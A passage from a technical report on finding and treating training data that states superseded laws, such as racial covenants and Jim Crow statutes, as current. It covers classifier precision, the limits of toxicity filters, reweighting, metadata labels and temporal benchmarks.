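In the full run, the model wrongly flagged several "fair housing" clauses as racial covenants. These clauses, which appear in some deeds from the 1970s, forbid racial discrimination and cite the 1968 act. The training data contained no such clauses, and the test missed the error because its pages from Santa Clara all dated from before the 1940s. A filter that deleted the misflagged pages would have removed statements of current law.

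The researchers fixed this by raising the threshold for the confidence score that the model gives each page. More than 90% of the wrong flags from this later period scored below 75%, and no known covenant did, so they kept only flags that scored at least 75%. They also dropped any that contained the phrase "fair housing". Raising a threshold usually lowers recall somewhat, so the best setting depends on what a developer will do with the flagged text. A wrong flag matters more if it leads to deletion than if it only adds a label.

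Deeds are also an easier case than a training corpus, because almost any deed that contains a racial covenant states it as a rule in force. The system did not have to distinguish these deeds from court judgments or history books that quote covenants. A developer would need to add texts that quote covenants to the training and test sets before using the same approach on a mixed corpus.

### Why most flags can be wrong

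Suppose that 1% of the passages in a corpus assert a superseded rule. A classifier finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others. For 10,000 passages:

- 100 assert the rule, and the classifier flags 95 of them.
- 9,900 do not, and it flags 198 of them.
- It therefore flags 293 passages, of which 95, or 32%, deserve it.

Only about one flag in three is right, even though the classifier's error rates look low. In general,

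precision = *r*π / [*r*π + *f*(1 − π)]

where π is the share of passages that assert the rule, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of other passages that the classifier wrongly flags. To reach 90% precision in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

Precision measured on a test set can be far too optimistic if asserting passages make up a larger share of the test set than of the corpus. davanstrien's *jim-crow-laws-claude-code* describes ModernBERT, a newer language model, retrained on the North Carolina labels. On 357 test sections, it reached 93.5% precision and 99% recall. But 102 of those sections were Jim Crow laws, while known Jim Crow laws make up only about 0.65% of the state's legislation from the period. The model wrongly flagged 7 of the other 255 test sections, or 2.7%. With the same error rates across the state's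 legislation, only about one in five flagged sections would be a Jim Crow law. This estimate is rough because the test sections were not a random sample of the state's laws.

The Santa Clara test had the same weakness. Roughly seven in ten test pages contained a covenant, compared with fewer than 2 in 1,000 deeds in the full collection. The fine-tuned model made no false flags on the 200 or so test pages without a covenant, but that result is compatible with a false-positive rate of 1%. Across 5.2 million pages, that rate would have produced about 52,000 false flags, several times the number of real covenants.

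Surani and colleagues checked 200 random flags from the final results and found 2 wrong, which puts precision between 96.4% and 99.7% with 95% confidence. This kind of check takes little effort, and any developer who flags training data can do it.

Overall accuracy is even less informative than precision measured on an unrepresentative test set. University of South Carolina Libraries' *On the Books* reports that the state's classifier labeled 99.5% of 300,000 sentences correctly. Historians found about 500 sentences wrongly flagged as Jim Crow and 875 Jim Crow sentences that the model had been unable to label. If 1% of sentences were Jim Crow, a model that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate. The 99.5% figure also seems to omit any Jim Crow sentences that the model confidently misclassified.

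### Measuring what the classifier misses

Checking for missed passages is much harder than checking for wrong flags. In the example of 10,000 passages, the 5 that the classifier misses are scattered among 9,707 unflagged ones. An auditor who reads 1,000 of those at random will find about 0.5 missed passages on average, so finding none proves very little.

One alternative is to read the passages that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. Another is to keep some known examples out of the training data and count how many the classifier finds. On the Books could have used some of Murray's laws this way, though that would have left fewer examples for training.

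A developer can also estimate the total number of passages that assert an old rule by comparing two independent searches. Suppose a classifier finds 95, a keyword search finds 80, and 76 appear in both results. The classifier found 76 of the keyword search's 80 passages, or 95%. If it found the same share across the whole corpus, the total is 95 / 0.95 = 100. This estimate will be too low if both methods miss the same passages, which is likely when a rule uses coded language.

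Some racial covenants excluded people without using racial terms. Surani and colleagues cite a Detroit covenant against buyers who "would be injurious to the locality", which Michigan's supreme court read in 1927 as excluding African Americans. A keyword search would miss this covenant, and a model trained mainly on pages that contain racial terms might miss it too. The 99.4% recall in Santa Clara was measured on a test set built partly from pages with racial terms, so recall on the whole collection could be lower.

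In Virginia's laws, explicitly discriminatory wording peaked in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, while coded language such as the term "qualified voter" became more common. A classifier that finds only explicit wording could therefore make discrimination in law seem to fade earlier than it did, and a change-point test on its output would misdate the decline.

### Why a toxicity score is a poor substitute

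Toxicity filters, which many developers already run, are an unreliable way to find passages that state an old rule as current, because they score text for insults, slurs and hateful content. They can miss a polite passage that asserts an abolished rule, and they can flag a judgment that strikes the rule down if it quotes offensive words.

Henderson and colleagues ran four toxicity filters on sentences from U.S. Supreme Court opinions. These are the scores for three of them, where 1 is the most toxic:

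| Sentence | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dred Scott* (1857), denying citizenship to Black descendants of enslaved people | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| *Loving* (1967), quoting a ban on interracial marriage that it struck down | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Hunter* (1969), noting that the majority needs no protection against discrimination | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

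All four filters scored the reporting passage from *Loving* higher than the asserting passage from *Dred Scott*. Toxigen also scored the harmless sentence from *Hunter* above *Dred Scott*. As Henderson and colleagues point out, such filters could easily delete *Loving* and *Hunter* from a corpus and leave *Dred Scott*.

The same problem appears across many opinions. The share of sentences that filters flagged as toxic rose sharply in civil rights cases from 1950 to 1970, when courts were dismantling legal segregation and probably quoting many of the laws they struck down. The filters agreed very little on which sentences were toxic, especially in the oldest opinions.

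Adding context doesn't reliably make toxicity scores more accurate. When Henderson and colleagues took 5,000 sentences that Toxigen had labelled toxic and added the two sentences before and after each, the scores fell by 55 to 57 percentage points. Some of that drop may be correct, because context can show that a sentence is a quotation, but scores also fell for plainly toxic passages. A developer could get a different result just by cutting documents into longer pieces.

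Henderson and colleagues propose learning filtering rules from legal decisions. Their main example is about privacy and uses decisions from the Board of Immigration Appeals, which publishes some applicants' names and replaces others with initials. These choices serve as ready-made labels for training a model. A small model trained on them predicted which paragraphs should hide a name with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 80%. It was more likely to predict initials when the text mentioned asylum or torture.

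A similar approach might work for superseded law. Court opinions that apply a rule could serve as examples of asserting it, and later opinions that quote the same rule before rejecting it could serve as examples of reporting it. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a classifier trained only on court opinions might do badly on leaflets and web pages.

### A toxicity classifier for old books and newspapers

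Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, built a toxicity classifier called Celadon to filter Common Corpus, a large public-domain training dataset made up mostly of texts from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. An existing filter trained on web text did poorly on it. That filter gave higher scores to text with many capital letters and reacted to words such as "fear" and "army".

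Celadon scores each passage from 0 to 3 for bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion and disability, and for violence. A passage that mentions a stereotype objectively gets 0, one that implies a biased belief gets 1, one that clearly expresses such a belief gets 2, and one that promotes hatred gets 3. Labellers were to ignore slurs so that the scores would depend on meaning. This scale comes closer than a word list to separating passages that assert a belief from those that report it, but it measures the author's attitude, not whether a rule is still in force.

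People labelled only 15 passages. Arnett and colleagues used these to write instructions for Llama 3.1, which labelled 2 million more in nine languages. They then trained Celadon, a much smaller model, on 640,808 of the passages Llama had labelled. Celadon labelled 100,000 passages in 5 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 205 minutes for Llama.

For racial bias, Celadon reached 95% precision and 95% recall on about 133,000 test passages. Arnett and colleagues warn that such figures are misleading because most passages score 0. In the training data, 93% of passages scored 0 for race, so a model that always answered 0 would have looked nearly as good. A weighted accuracy measure that allows for this imbalance gave 73%. The test labels came from Llama, so all these figures measure agreement with Llama, not with human readers.

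The thresholds would let through many passages that state an old rule as if it still held. Arnett and colleagues leave a passage untreated if its five Celadon scores total 3 or less and none is above 2. A calmly worded racial covenant could score 2 for race and 0 for everything else, and so stay in the corpus unchanged. That may be reasonable for a filter meant to preserve historical text, but it makes Celadon a poor detector of superseded rules.

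### Facts that can go out of date

Another kind of filter looks for statements that could become false over time, regardless of their tone. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, built one while training a series of models meant to know nothing from after a chosen year. They sorted the pretraining text by date, but the example instructions and answers for post-training had no useful dates, so they had a small model, GPT-5-nano, label each example as timeless or time-sensitive and kept only the timeless ones.

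The prompt lists laws, policies and regulations "tied to a specific time frame" among the time-sensitive facts, along with office-holders, prices and recent events. Mathematics, programming and general advice count as timeless. Six datasets shrank by 11%, from 742,055 examples to 660,421, although limits on length and language may explain part of the reduction. The description of the filter gives no error rates.

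This filter is more useful here than a toxicity score because it flags statements of law, any of which can go out of date. But it doesn't detect whether a rule has already changed, so a developer would still have to check each flagged statement against the legal record.

The prompt could also lead the model to remove accurate history and keep outdated rules. The model would probably remove "In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled that courts may not enforce racial covenants" because it describes a dated event. It might keep "Tenants must object in writing," even after the law had changed, because the sentence has no date and reads like general advice. To work for superseded law, the prompt would need to cover undated rules and treat accurate history as safe.

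### Scanning errors and the choice of labellers

OCR errors affect every step of work on old text. On the Books estimates that its software read 83.76% of words correctly, and adjusting the images first hardly helped. Losing the word "not" can turn a ban into a permission. The software had particular trouble with the digits 3 and 8, so it could misread 1938 as 1988, which would place a law in the wrong regime. The project also found 27,327 errors in how its programs had split the text into chapters and sections, and such errors can separate a rule from the sentence that repeals it.

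In Santa Clara, the OCR software misread "Caucasian" as "Causasan" and similar misspellings, which a simple keyword search misses. The fine-tuned model handled such errors well. Surani and colleagues left out deeds from before 1902, which were handwritten, because they found no OCR tool that could read them well. The developer of the retrained North Carolina model warns that it may do worse on well-scanned pages because it was trained on noisy ones.

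The choice of labellers matters as much as the quality of the scans. UNC Libraries acknowledges that scholars may disagree about which laws count as Jim Crow laws, and that race in some way affected every law passed while Black voters were disfranchised. In the published training set, every example from Paschal's list and 92% of those from Murray's are labelled as Jim Crow laws, so a classifier trained on these examples partly learns what those two scholars chose to collect. A discriminatory law that neither scholar listed may appear in the training set as a negative example.

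Using a language model as the labeller doesn't remove this bias. When Arnett and colleagues compared three models, Claude 3 Haiku often gave higher scores than the human labellers and GPT-3.5 gave lower ones. They chose Llama because it agreed best with people, but they compared the models on very few passages. Even Llama was oversensitive to descriptions of violence.

In South Carolina, two legal scholars reviewed the first 15,000 sentences, and historians checked the results for the full collection. A lawyer is probably better at judging whether a passage treats a superseded rule as binding, while a historian may be more likely to recognise coded wording. A developer who records each person's labels separately can later check whether the classifier has learned the rule in the guide or one labeller's habits.

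## Reweighting, labelling or removing the flagged data

A developer who has flagged the passages that state a superseded rule as current has five main options. The table shows what each would do to the 1940 Santa Clara deed with a racial covenant.

| Option | What happens to the deed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | The model never sees it | The model loses evidence of past law |
| Down-weight it | It counts for less in training | The model can still learn the old rule |
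| Label it with a date | The model reads "1940" before the deed | A label helps less when a user's question has no date |
| Add a correcting note | The model reads that courts stopped enforcing such clauses in 1948 | Someone has to write and check the note |
| Train separate models by period | Only the model for its period learns from it | Each model learns from less text |

Flagging errors matter most when the flagged data is removed, because each wrong flag deletes a harmless passage. Researchers have tested versions of most of these options, but mainly on topics, web addresses and dated facts. No published experiment seems to compare them on superseded law.

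### What removal costs

Removing old documents is simple, but a model also learns things from them that are still true. T.Y.S.S, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) measured this in *ChronosLex* for software that classifies legal documents. Four of their six tasks involved tagging British and EU laws by topic, with a broad and a narrow set of topics for each. The other two involved predicting which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights an applicant alleged a state had violated, and which a court found it had violated. They split each training set into an older and a newer half, then tested the models on documents from later years.

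The newer half of the training data always gave better results than the older half, but using both halves gave the best results on every task. On EU laws with broad topics, for example, the micro-F1 score (F1 calculated over all decisions together) was 72.2 with the older half, 76.2 with the newer half and 78.6 with both. Deleting the older half would therefore have lowered this score by 2.4 points. Deleting only the passages that assert an old rule should lower it less, although nobody seems to have measured this.

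Removal also makes it harder for a model to apply old law to old facts, as in the Thai case about the insured woman's sister. A model that was not trained on the 1999 text could answer only from the current one.

### Importance weights

*Reweighting* keeps the old text but makes some examples count more or less than others. The standard method is *importance weighting*. Suppose a developer has documents drawn from one distribution, p_train(*x*), but wants a model that does well on another, p_target(*x*). Each document gets the weight

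*v*(*x*) = p_target(*x*) / p_train(*x*).

Half of the invented corpus of 800 housing documents dates from before 1948. If a developer wants that half to make up 20% of the training data, each early document gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and each later one 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so 0.25 and 1 work equally well.

The model then learns by minimising the weighted loss

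L = Σ *vᵢ* ℓ*ᵢ* / Σ *vᵢ*

where ℓ*ᵢ* is its loss on document *i*. The method works because p_train cancels:

Σ p_train(*x*) · [p_target(*x*) / p_train(*x*)] · ℓ(*x*) = Σ p_target(*x*) · ℓ(*x*)

The weighted loss on the training documents therefore equals, on average, the loss on the target documents. This holds only if the corpus contains some examples of everything in the target, because reweighting cannot add text about a new statute that nobody has written about yet.

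Developers seldom know p_target, so a simpler rule may have to do. One is to let the weight decay with age:

*v* = 2^(−age/*h*)

where *h* is the number of years in which the weight halves. This needs only a date for each document, but it treats all old text alike. With a half-life of ten years, Bangladesh's Penal Code of 1860 would get about one hundred-thousandth of the weight of a new act, although it is still in force.

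### Why a weight can leave the answer wrong

Importance weights correct for a change in how often each kind of input appears, P(*x*), but not for a change in the right answer to a given question, P(*y*|*x*). Of the ten pages about a filing deadline, eight give the old figure of 30 days and two give the amended figure of 60. All ten answer the same question, so a weight that depends only on the question multiplies them all by the same number, and the model still assigns a probability of 0.8 to the old deadline.

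A weight that corrects the answer has to depend on *y* as well:

*v*(*x*, *y*) = [p_target(*x*) / p_train(*x*)] · [P_target(*y*|*x*) / P_train(*y*|*x*)]

If only P(*x*) has changed, the second factor is 1. In the deadline example, that factor is 0/0.8 = 0 for the old figure and 1/0.2 = 5 for the new one, so the exact correction deletes the eight old pages and counts each new page five times. But to calculate these weights, someone must already have looked up which deadline is right.

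Giving the old pages a small weight is a compromise. If they make up a share *w* of the pages and the developer multiplies their weight by *a*, their new share is

*w*′ = *aw* / (*aw* + 1 − *w*).

With *w* = 0.8, a multiplier of 0.25 lowers the share of the old deadline to 50%, and a multiplier of 0.1 lowers it to 29%. If no page gives the new deadline, *w* and *w*′ are both 1, however small the multiplier. Down-weighting can therefore help only when the corpus also contains the new rule, and adding more text about that rule may help more.

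### Weighting the invented corpus

In the invented corpus, 148 of the 800 documents (18.5%) assert that a racial covenant binds. Of these, 122 date from before 1948. A developer who knows only the dates could give all 400 early documents a weight of 0.25. The weighted share that asserts the rule is then

(0.25 × 122 + 26) / (0.25 × 400 + 400) = 56.5 / 500 = 11.3%.

Weighting also has a cost, because a model learns less from a document that counts for a quarter. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted documents that would carry as much statistical information as the weighted set:

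*n*_eff = (Σ *vᵢ*)² / Σ *vᵢ*²

Here it is 500² / (0.0625 × 400 + 400) = 588, so the developer has in effect lost 212 documents.

A developer with accurate flags could instead give the lower weight only to the 122 early documents that assert the rule. This reduces the share further, to 56.5 / 708.5 = 8.0%, with an effective sample size of 732. The table compares these two choices with others.

| Treatment | Share asserting the rule | Effective sample size |
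|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.5% | 800 |
| Weight of 0.25 for all documents before 1948 | 11.3% | 588 |
| Weight that halves every ten years | 11.0% | 514 |
| Weight of 0.25 for the 122 early asserting documents | 8.0% | 732 |
| Remove all documents before 1948 | 6.5% | 400 |
| Remove the 122 early asserting documents | 3.8% | 678 |
| Remove all 148 asserting documents | 0% | 652 |

Flagging is worth the effort here because lowering the weights of the 122 flagged documents loses far less information than lowering the weights of all 400 early ones, and it further reduces the share of the data that asserts the rule. Selecting documents by date alone also misses the 26 later ones that assert the rule.

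These percentages are shares of data. A model trained on the 8.0% version won't necessarily state the old rule 8.0% of the time, because its answer also depends on the wording of the question, what the other documents say about covenants, and post-training.

### Whether weights still matter in deep networks

Weights may affect a neural network less than the formulas suggest. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs in photographs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights clearly affected how many images the network labelled as dogs, but after enough passes through the data the effect had almost disappeared.

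Their explanation is that a large network can eventually fit every training example. A small model has to make some mistakes, and the example weights determine which mistakes add the least to its training loss. A network that makes no mistakes on its training data has no such trade-off. Flipping 5% of the training labels didn't change the result, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too.

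Leaving out some examples from one class did have a lasting effect. So did a penalty on large parameters, to some extent, but *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) points out that the size of this effect depends on settings unrelated to the importance weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained theoretically why the effect of importance weighting fades. A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached the same conclusion as the original experiments.

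All this work concerns classifiers, and how far it applies to large language models seems to be an open question. In pretraining, a model typically trains on most documents only a few times and never predicts them perfectly, so weights probably keep much of their effect. Even in Byrd and Lipton's test with BERT, a small language model, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, while developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

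When a model is trained for many passes on a small legal dataset, it is safer to include each old document with a probability of 0.25 than to include all of them and multiply their loss by 0.25.

### Sampling recent text more often

No published experiment seems to reweight pretraining data by legal or social regime. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) came closest in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They compared small language models trained on all available web text up to a given year with models trained only on the last five years of it, and measured how well each predicted text from the following year.

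The models trained on recent text usually did better on web pages and on biomedical articles from PubMed, but had no clear advantage on arXiv papers. Thomas and colleagues advise developers to sample older text less often rather than discard it. However, they compared a five-year window with the full history, so the results don't show how well a gradual reduction works.

Recent text also helped later in training. When the researchers continued to train the models on text from a single year, the latest year gave the best results for PubMed every time, and for arXiv in 12 of 18 cases. In another test, they used a limited number of expert-labelled examples to teach a model to classify software vulnerabilities. Choosing the examples from the latest year rather than from all earlier years raised accuracy on the next year's cases by an average of 2.63 percentage points.

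For superseded law, these results are encouraging but indirect. The web pages were dated by when they were crawled, so a "recent" page could contain a 1935 deed. Predicting next year's text also depends mostly on vocabulary and subject, so a model can improve at it without learning that a statute has changed.

Training on new text doesn't necessarily erase a model's earlier knowledge. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes training six models further on text from after their knowledge cutoffs. Five of the six also improved on questions about the period before their cutoffs. This is useful for preserving historical knowledge, but a model may retain repealed rules too. Better scores on older questions don't show which version of a rule a model will give when the old and new versions conflict.

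### Group-robust training

Importance weights require a target distribution, but a developer may not know what people will ask next year. *Group-robust training* divides the data into groups and is meant to keep the model from doing badly on any of them. In *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2022) tested this on tagging British and EU laws by topic.

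The passage of time made the task harder. A standard model scored a micro-F1 of 89.3 on broad topics in British law when laws from all years were mixed at random, but only 80.4 when it was trained on laws from 1975 to 2002 and tested on laws from 2008 to 2018.

Chalkidis and Søgaard treated each topic as a group, with L(*g*) as the average loss on group *g*. The simplest method, Group Uniform, minimises the plain average of these losses, so a rare topic counts as much as a common one. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) shifts weight towards the groups on which the model is doing worst. At each step it updates the weight *c* of every group:

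*c*_g ← *c*_g · e^L(*g*) / Σ *c*_j · e^L(*j*)

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) adds a penalty if the best classifier differs between groups. Spectral decoupling penalises overconfidence without using groups, by adding λ times the average squared output to the loss.

The table gives macro-F1 scores, which average over topics and so count rare and common ones equally, for the narrower topics.

| Method | British laws | EU laws |
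|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 36.6 | 40.7 |
| Showing rare topics more often | 38.8 | 54.7 |
| Group Uniform | 56.1 | 50.4 |
| Group DRO | 28.5 | 27.8 |
| IRM | 59.6 | 54.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 59.8 | 52.5 |

Most of the gains came from rare topics. Micro-F1, which common topics dominate, rose by only about three points with spectral decoupling. Group DRO did badly because rare topics were missing from many training steps, and their weights shrank almost to zero.

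These are large improvements, but they address a different problem from superseded law. Chalkidis and Søgaard call the change over time "concept drift", but they mainly measured how often each topic appears. Getting better at recognising a rare topic does not teach a model which version of a law is in force.

They suggested using periods as groups in future work, which T.Y.S.S and colleagues then tried. In theory, this method is limited when rules conflict. Suppose one group holds the pages with the 30-day deadline, another holds those with the 60-day deadline, and nothing in the text shows which period a page comes from. To minimize the worse of the two losses, the model has to give each deadline a probability of 0.5. That improves on 0.8 for the old rule, but the method can't lower it further because it gives performance on the old pages equal importance.

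### Training in order of date

T.Y.S.S and colleagues also tried training on the oldest documents first and the newest last. This order can make the model forget useful older material, so they combined it with methods that limit forgetting. One is replay, which mixes stored older examples into each new batch. Another is LoRA, which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones.

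They repeatedly trained on everything up to one period and tested on the next. These are the average macro-F1 scores:

| Task | Standard | By date | By date, with replay | By date, with LoRA | Group DRO by period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British laws, broad topics | 79.0 | 80.0 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 78.1 |
| British laws, narrow topics | 55.6 | 56.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 52.7 |
| EU laws, broad topics | 64.7 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
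| EU laws, narrow topics | 35.6 | 34.6 | 39.6 | 40.4 | 34.7 |
| Human rights, violations found | 51.4 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 52.5 | 46.0 |
| Human rights, violations alleged | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.5 | 47.1 | 45.3 |

Training in date order alone helped only on British laws. On the other tasks, the models seem to have overfitted to the most recent documents. Adding replay or LoRA mostly gave better scores than standard training, though some differences are tiny compared with the variation between periods.

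*ChronosLex* concludes that the methods for limiting forgetting beat standard training on every task and measure, but its results include exceptions, such as LoRA on alleged violations. It also concludes that methods meant to work equally well across periods, including Group DRO and IRM, always did worse than standard training. However, IRM had a higher micro-F1 than standard training on violations found (76.3 against 69.3), although its macro-F1 was lower.

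T.Y.S.S and colleagues suggest that such methods suppress the differences between time periods, even though the model needs to learn from those differences. That fits the objection about the two deadlines. For superseded law, the examples stored for replay should also exclude passages that assert a rule no longer in force.

### Putting a label before each document

Labelling pages by date can in principle resolve the conflict that reweighting can't. If the eight pages with the old deadline begin with "2015" and the two pages with the new deadline begin with "2024", the model can learn both deadlines and which year each goes with. Training with such labels is called *metadata conditioning*.

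Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested labelling with web addresses. For the first 90% of training, they put the name of the source website before each document but did not train the model to predict the name. For the last 10%, a "cooldown", they used text without labels so that the model would also work without them.

A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training on the same 160 billion tokens. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Without the cooldown, the average fell to 50.3% when the test questions had no label.

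Users could also steer the model by starting the prompt with a label, such as a web address. On one set of common-sense questions, the model got 60.9% right when the label was the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it was the address of an anonymous message board known for offensive posts.

Replacing the website names with meaningless codes worked just as well, as long as each site kept the same code. The model evidently benefited from learning which documents belong together. This suggests a code for each legal regime might work as well as a year, but Gao and colleagues did not test dates. They note that Dhingra and colleagues used timestamps as labels in their 2022 work on facts that change over time.

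If the cooldown, the last 10% of training, mixes superseded and current law without labels, the model may again learn to give the old rule whenever a question has no date. A developer could limit the cooldown to text that states current law, though this too seems to be untested.

Labels can also do harm. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. Five yes-or-no labels identified each string's grammar. The researchers put none, one, three or all five labels before half of the training strings, depending on the model. They then tested whether each model could correctly complete a string from its beginning, without any labels.

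| Labels in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols given | 25 symbols given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

When the prompt contained only five symbols, the models trained with three or five labels almost always failed. They had relied on the labels to identify the grammar and had not learned to infer it from a short prompt. With longer prompts, they did as well as the model trained without labels, and sometimes better.

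Questions about law are often short, and one like "Can my landlord evict me without notice?" contains almost no evidence of its date. A model trained with detailed date labels might therefore do worse on it than a model trained without them. A company that runs a chatbot may be able to fix this simply by putting today's date in every prompt. In Higuchi and colleagues' experiments, the models trained with labels predicted text better when the labels were present at test time.

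### Correcting notes and dated answers

A note can be more specific than a date. One placed before the 1940 deed might read, "In 1948, courts stopped enforcing clauses like the one below." The note should come first because a language model predicts text from left to right, so a note after the deed can't affect how the model learns to predict the deed. The note also has to be in the same training window as the deed, or the model will train on the clause without it.

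The developer could go further and let the model read the clause without training it to predict those words, as Gao and colleagues did with their labels. The clause would then provide context for later text, including any court ruling that follows. No published study appears to have tested either this method or the correcting note on superseded law. The closest evidence is Gracia's finding that dates and labels in the prompt help models pick the corrected version of an EU text.

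There is better evidence that a model can retain both an old and a new answer. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes training models on facts that changed over time, treating the old fact as correct for its own period. The first stage was continued pretraining on both versions, and the second used a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

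The model gave the correct old fact for a stated period 78% of the time after the first stage and 95% after the second. Methods that edit a model's parameters directly reached 30% at most. With ordinary DPO, overall performance fell below that of the first stage, because most pairs differed only in style and the training made the model less likely to state facts it had just learned. The experiment didn't test laws, but the legal question "what was the deadline in 2015?" has the same structure as "who held this office in 2015?"

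### Separate models and steering

Training a separate model for each period keeps the regimes apart more strictly. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, split 100 billion tokens of web text into six two-year slices from 2013 to 2024 and trained a model with 480 million parameters on each. To answer a question about a given year, the system leaves out the models from later periods and combines the predictions of the rest:

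P(next token) = Σ *c*ₖ · Pₖ(next token)

Here Pₖ is the prediction of model *k* and the weights *c*ₖ add up to 1. The weights can be equal, or a small network called a router can learn to set them.

On about 10,000 questions whose answers change from year to year, the best versions scored roughly three points higher than ordinary models with around 3 billion parameters. But general ability was lower, with the best combination averaging 49.6% on eight standard tests, compared with 52.5% for a single model trained on all the text.

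The system prevents a model from using information from the future, which is the reverse of the problem with superseded law. All six models contribute to an answer about 2024. If a rule changed at the start of 2019, the three oldest models would have been trained only on the old version, and with equal weights the combined system could give that version a probability of 0.5. Faro and colleagues also sorted pages by crawl date, so even the newest slice contains older text. A developer could exclude the models from before a change, but would then need a different set of models for each rule.

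Another method leaves the trained model's parameters unchanged. Shin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TARDIS*, ran texts from two periods through a model and recorded the average internal activations for each. They then shifted the activations while the model was working:

*h*′ = *h* + α (*m*_target − *m*_train)

where *h* is the model's activation at one layer, *m* is the average for each period and α sets the strength of the shift. On three classification tasks, such as guessing a Twitter user's political party, this raised accuracy by up to 19.2%, but the average gains were only about 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points.

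On one task, identifying which newspaper published an article, the best value of α was negative, so shifting the activations towards the *training* period worked better. Shin and colleagues think a positive shift helps when the proportions of the answers change, and a negative shift helps when the vocabulary changes. Their small models only sorted texts into two or three classes. An average shift towards the style of 2024 seems unlikely to give a model information about which statutes had changed by then.

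### Which values to aim for

All these methods need a target, and the obvious one is current law and attitudes. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue against training a model only on present-day values. Every past society had moral blind spots, such as slavery, and ours probably has some too. If millions of people take advice from models trained on today's preferences, the models could reinforce those preferences and slow moral change. Qiu and colleagues call this *value lock-in* and propose that models learn from history how values change.

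To study this, the researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and further trained versions of Llama 3 on the text of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. The resulting 18 models, two for each century, stand in for the people of their time. The researchers use each model's answers to 5,104 questions to calculate 19 scores for its moral choices, values and worldview. They compare two models by the cosine similarity of their scores, which is 1 if the scores are in the same proportions.

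There are three tasks, each of which moves through history one century at a time:

- *PG-Follow* measures how closely an AI model matches the values of the current century.
- *PG-Predict* gives more credit for matching the values of later centuries.
- *PG-Coevolve* also trains the stand-in for humans on the AI model's answers, then measures how closely the stand-in matches the values of later centuries.

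The baseline methods are of two kinds. *Lifelong* methods retrain the model on each century's preferences. *Extrapolative* methods extend the past trend in preferences by one or two centuries and train on the result. These are the scores with DPO when each model built on the one before:

| Method | PG-Follow | PG-Predict | PG-Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 7.03 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Extrapolating one century | 6.95 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
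| Extrapolating two centuries | 6.68 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

Following the present did slightly better than extrapolation even on PG-Predict, the task designed to reward foresight. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate model to score answers, extrapolating two centuries did better on the first two tasks. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. They acknowledge that their text lacks cultural diversity and that the stand-ins reflect historical values only to a limited degree. The Llama models had also been trained on modern text before any from the thirteenth century.

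PG-Predict also treats resemblance to later centuries as moral progress. This assumes that later values are better, which is debatable because history includes reversals. North Carolina passed many of its segregation laws after the abolition of slavery, and California's voters overrode the state's fair housing laws in 1964.

The case for training towards current law and attitudes rests largely on accountability. Legislatures and courts make law in public, and citizens can challenge it or vote to change it. Anyone can also compare a model's answer with the statute book. Nobody can check a model against the values people will hold in 2126, so a developer who trains towards predicted values is in practice choosing them for everyone else. Current attitudes are a less clear target than current law, because people disagree and a survey average may represent few of them, but outsiders can still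 compare a model's answers with survey results.

Current law is the right target for questions about what the law is, even though the law has at times been badly wrong. In 1947, the correct answer to a question about the law would have been that courts could remove the Shelleys from their home, and the family would have needed to know that. A model's answer can state a rule accurately and also include the arguments against it. The argument for learning from moral change is stronger for questions about what people ought to do.

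Old text about both laws and social norms is worth keeping somewhere. A model can't learn how values changed from a corpus that contains only the latest ones, and courts still apply old laws to events that happened while those laws were in force. A developer who removes passages from a training set can store them with their dates and the reason for removal, much as California's counties keep the originals of the covenants they redact.

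## Benchmarks that measure performance on later data

After removing, reweighting or labelling superseded text, a developer has to test whether the trained model has improved. The usual test for time-related problems is to train a model on data up to a certain date and measure how well it does on later data. Researchers have built many such benchmarks since 2020, mostly from news, scientific papers and web pages.

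### Random and chronological splits

In a *random split*, a developer shuffles all the examples and sets some aside for testing, so the test examples come from the same years as the training examples. In a *chronological split*, every test example is later than every training example.

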